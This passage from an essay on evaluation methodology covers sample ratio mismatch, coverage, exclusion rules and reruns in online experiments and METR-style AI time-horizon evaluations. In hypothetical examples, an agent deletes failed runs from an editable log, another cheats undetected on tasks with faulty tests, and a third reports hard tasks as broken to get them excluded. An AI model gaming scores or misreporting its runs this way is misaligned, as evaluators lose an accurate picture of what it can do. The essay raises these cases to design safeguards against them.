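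Missing users can also hide an improvement. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019) describes a Microsoft test that added more items to a rotating display on the MSN home page. Engagement appeared to fall because some people used the new display so heavily that the company's bot filter removed them from the data. After the company corrected this, the new version did better. About 6% of the company's experiments had a sample ratio mismatch, meaning that the group sizes differed from the planned split.

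A company that runs 1,000 experiments will see about two splits as uneven as 5,000 to 4,700 by chance, so frequent testers need a stricter threshold. An even split can also hide a problem. For example, the new version could drive away 300 unhappy users while a technical fault removes 300 random users of the old one.

A fixed list makes the check more sensitive. In the earlier survey example, 800 users of the old version and 760 of the new one remained. If the company only tests whether those 1,560 users split evenly, the gap is unremarkable, with a p-value of about 0.31. But the company knows it assigned exactly 1,000 users to each version, so it can compare retention rates of 80% and 76%, which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

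Evaluators can compare exclusion rates between AI models in the same way. If one model is missing 2 of its 100 runs and another is missing 14 of 100, the difference is probably not due to chance, and someone should read the logs before comparing the scores.

### Coverage and reasons for exclusion

If an evaluator reports "70%, with 90% coverage", meaning that 90% of the planned runs counted and 70% of those succeeded, readers can work out that the success rate over all planned runs is between 63% and 73%. A risk-coverage curve gives the same kind of information for models that can decline to answer. It plots the error rate on answered questions against the share of questions answered.

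A count of exclusions by cause is better still. Clinical trial reports usually include a diagram showing how many patients the researchers assigned to each group, how many they lost and why, and how many they analysed. An AI evaluation could do the same for runs that crashed, timed out, ended in a refusal or involved cheating.

Human baselines can have missing cases too. METR usually estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, which leaves out those who failed. Suppose two experts finish a task in two hours each and a third gives up after eight. The mean of the successful times is two hours. If the third expert had finished in just over eight hours, the mean of all three times would be about 3.2 hours. The task would then count as longer, which would raise the time horizon of an AI that completed it.

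*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An exclusion that affects all models in roughly the same way distorts a trend less than it distorts a single estimate.

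### Setting exclusion rules before seeing results

An evaluator can report coverage honestly and still choose exclusions that favour a particular answer. For example, an evaluator might exclude publicly available tasks because a model could have seen the solutions in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. METR (2026) found that excluding them made little difference to most models' 50% time horizons but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. The model had done very well on some of these tasks, apparently by legitimate means. Either choice is defensible, so an evaluator who picks one after seeing the results could make Opus 4.6 look much better or much worse. Setting the rule in advance prevents this, and publishing both results, as METR did, shows readers how much the exclusion changes the estimate.

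Evaluators also need a rule for repeating runs. METR often has to restart runs because its own systems break or a task needs fixing. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its runs, and an evaluator reruns a quarter of the failures because they look like technical faults. If there were no faults, the agent passes 60% of the reruns and its score rises to 66%. A fair rule would list the error messages that justify a rerun and require one whenever such a message appears, even if the agent passed. Fergusson and colleagues' conditions for dropping patients from a trial also work here, with reviewers who don't know which model produced a run or how it scored.

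The optimizer must also be unable to change the record of planned and started runs. An agent that can edit the log can delete a failed run, and a developer that runs the evaluation can stop a run that is going badly and never report that it began. One safeguard is for an outside evaluator to number every run before it starts and account for every number at the end.

### Stale lists and justified exclusions

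Fixed lists go out of date. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which suggests that changing the tasks didn't distort the comparison much. Running the same models on both lists is a good way to check for distortion, but it works only for models that are still available.

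Broken tasks are another reason to change a task list. METR cites the risk of broken tasks as one reason it doesn't report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach that level without cheating.

Counting every missing or failed run against a model can also hide what it can do. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which over half of an agent's failures involved errors in using tools, and others in which a refusal counted as a failure. A scoring bug in one of METR's task sources made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16% too low. On an airline customer service benchmark, errors and ambiguities in the tasks hid nearly half of what agents could do reliably. These problems matter most when evaluators test for dangerous abilities, because a score that is too low is falsely reassuring. For online services, treating every departure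 as a failure also creates the incentive, described in the previous section, to trap users.

The failure rule is especially unfair to an agent that reports a broken task. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks have faulty tests that no correct solution can pass, and two agents each solve 60 of the other 95. One agent reports the five faults and stops, while the other cheats on all five without anyone noticing. The honest agent scores 60% and the cheating one 65%. Training on these scores rewards cheating and discourages reporting faults.

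Excluding a task whenever an agent reports it as broken would create the opposite incentive, since an agent could get rid of any task it found hard. Reviewers have to check the reports without knowing which agent made them. If they confirm a fault, they can remove the task for every agent, including those that passed it. Both agents then score 60 out of 95, or 63.2%.
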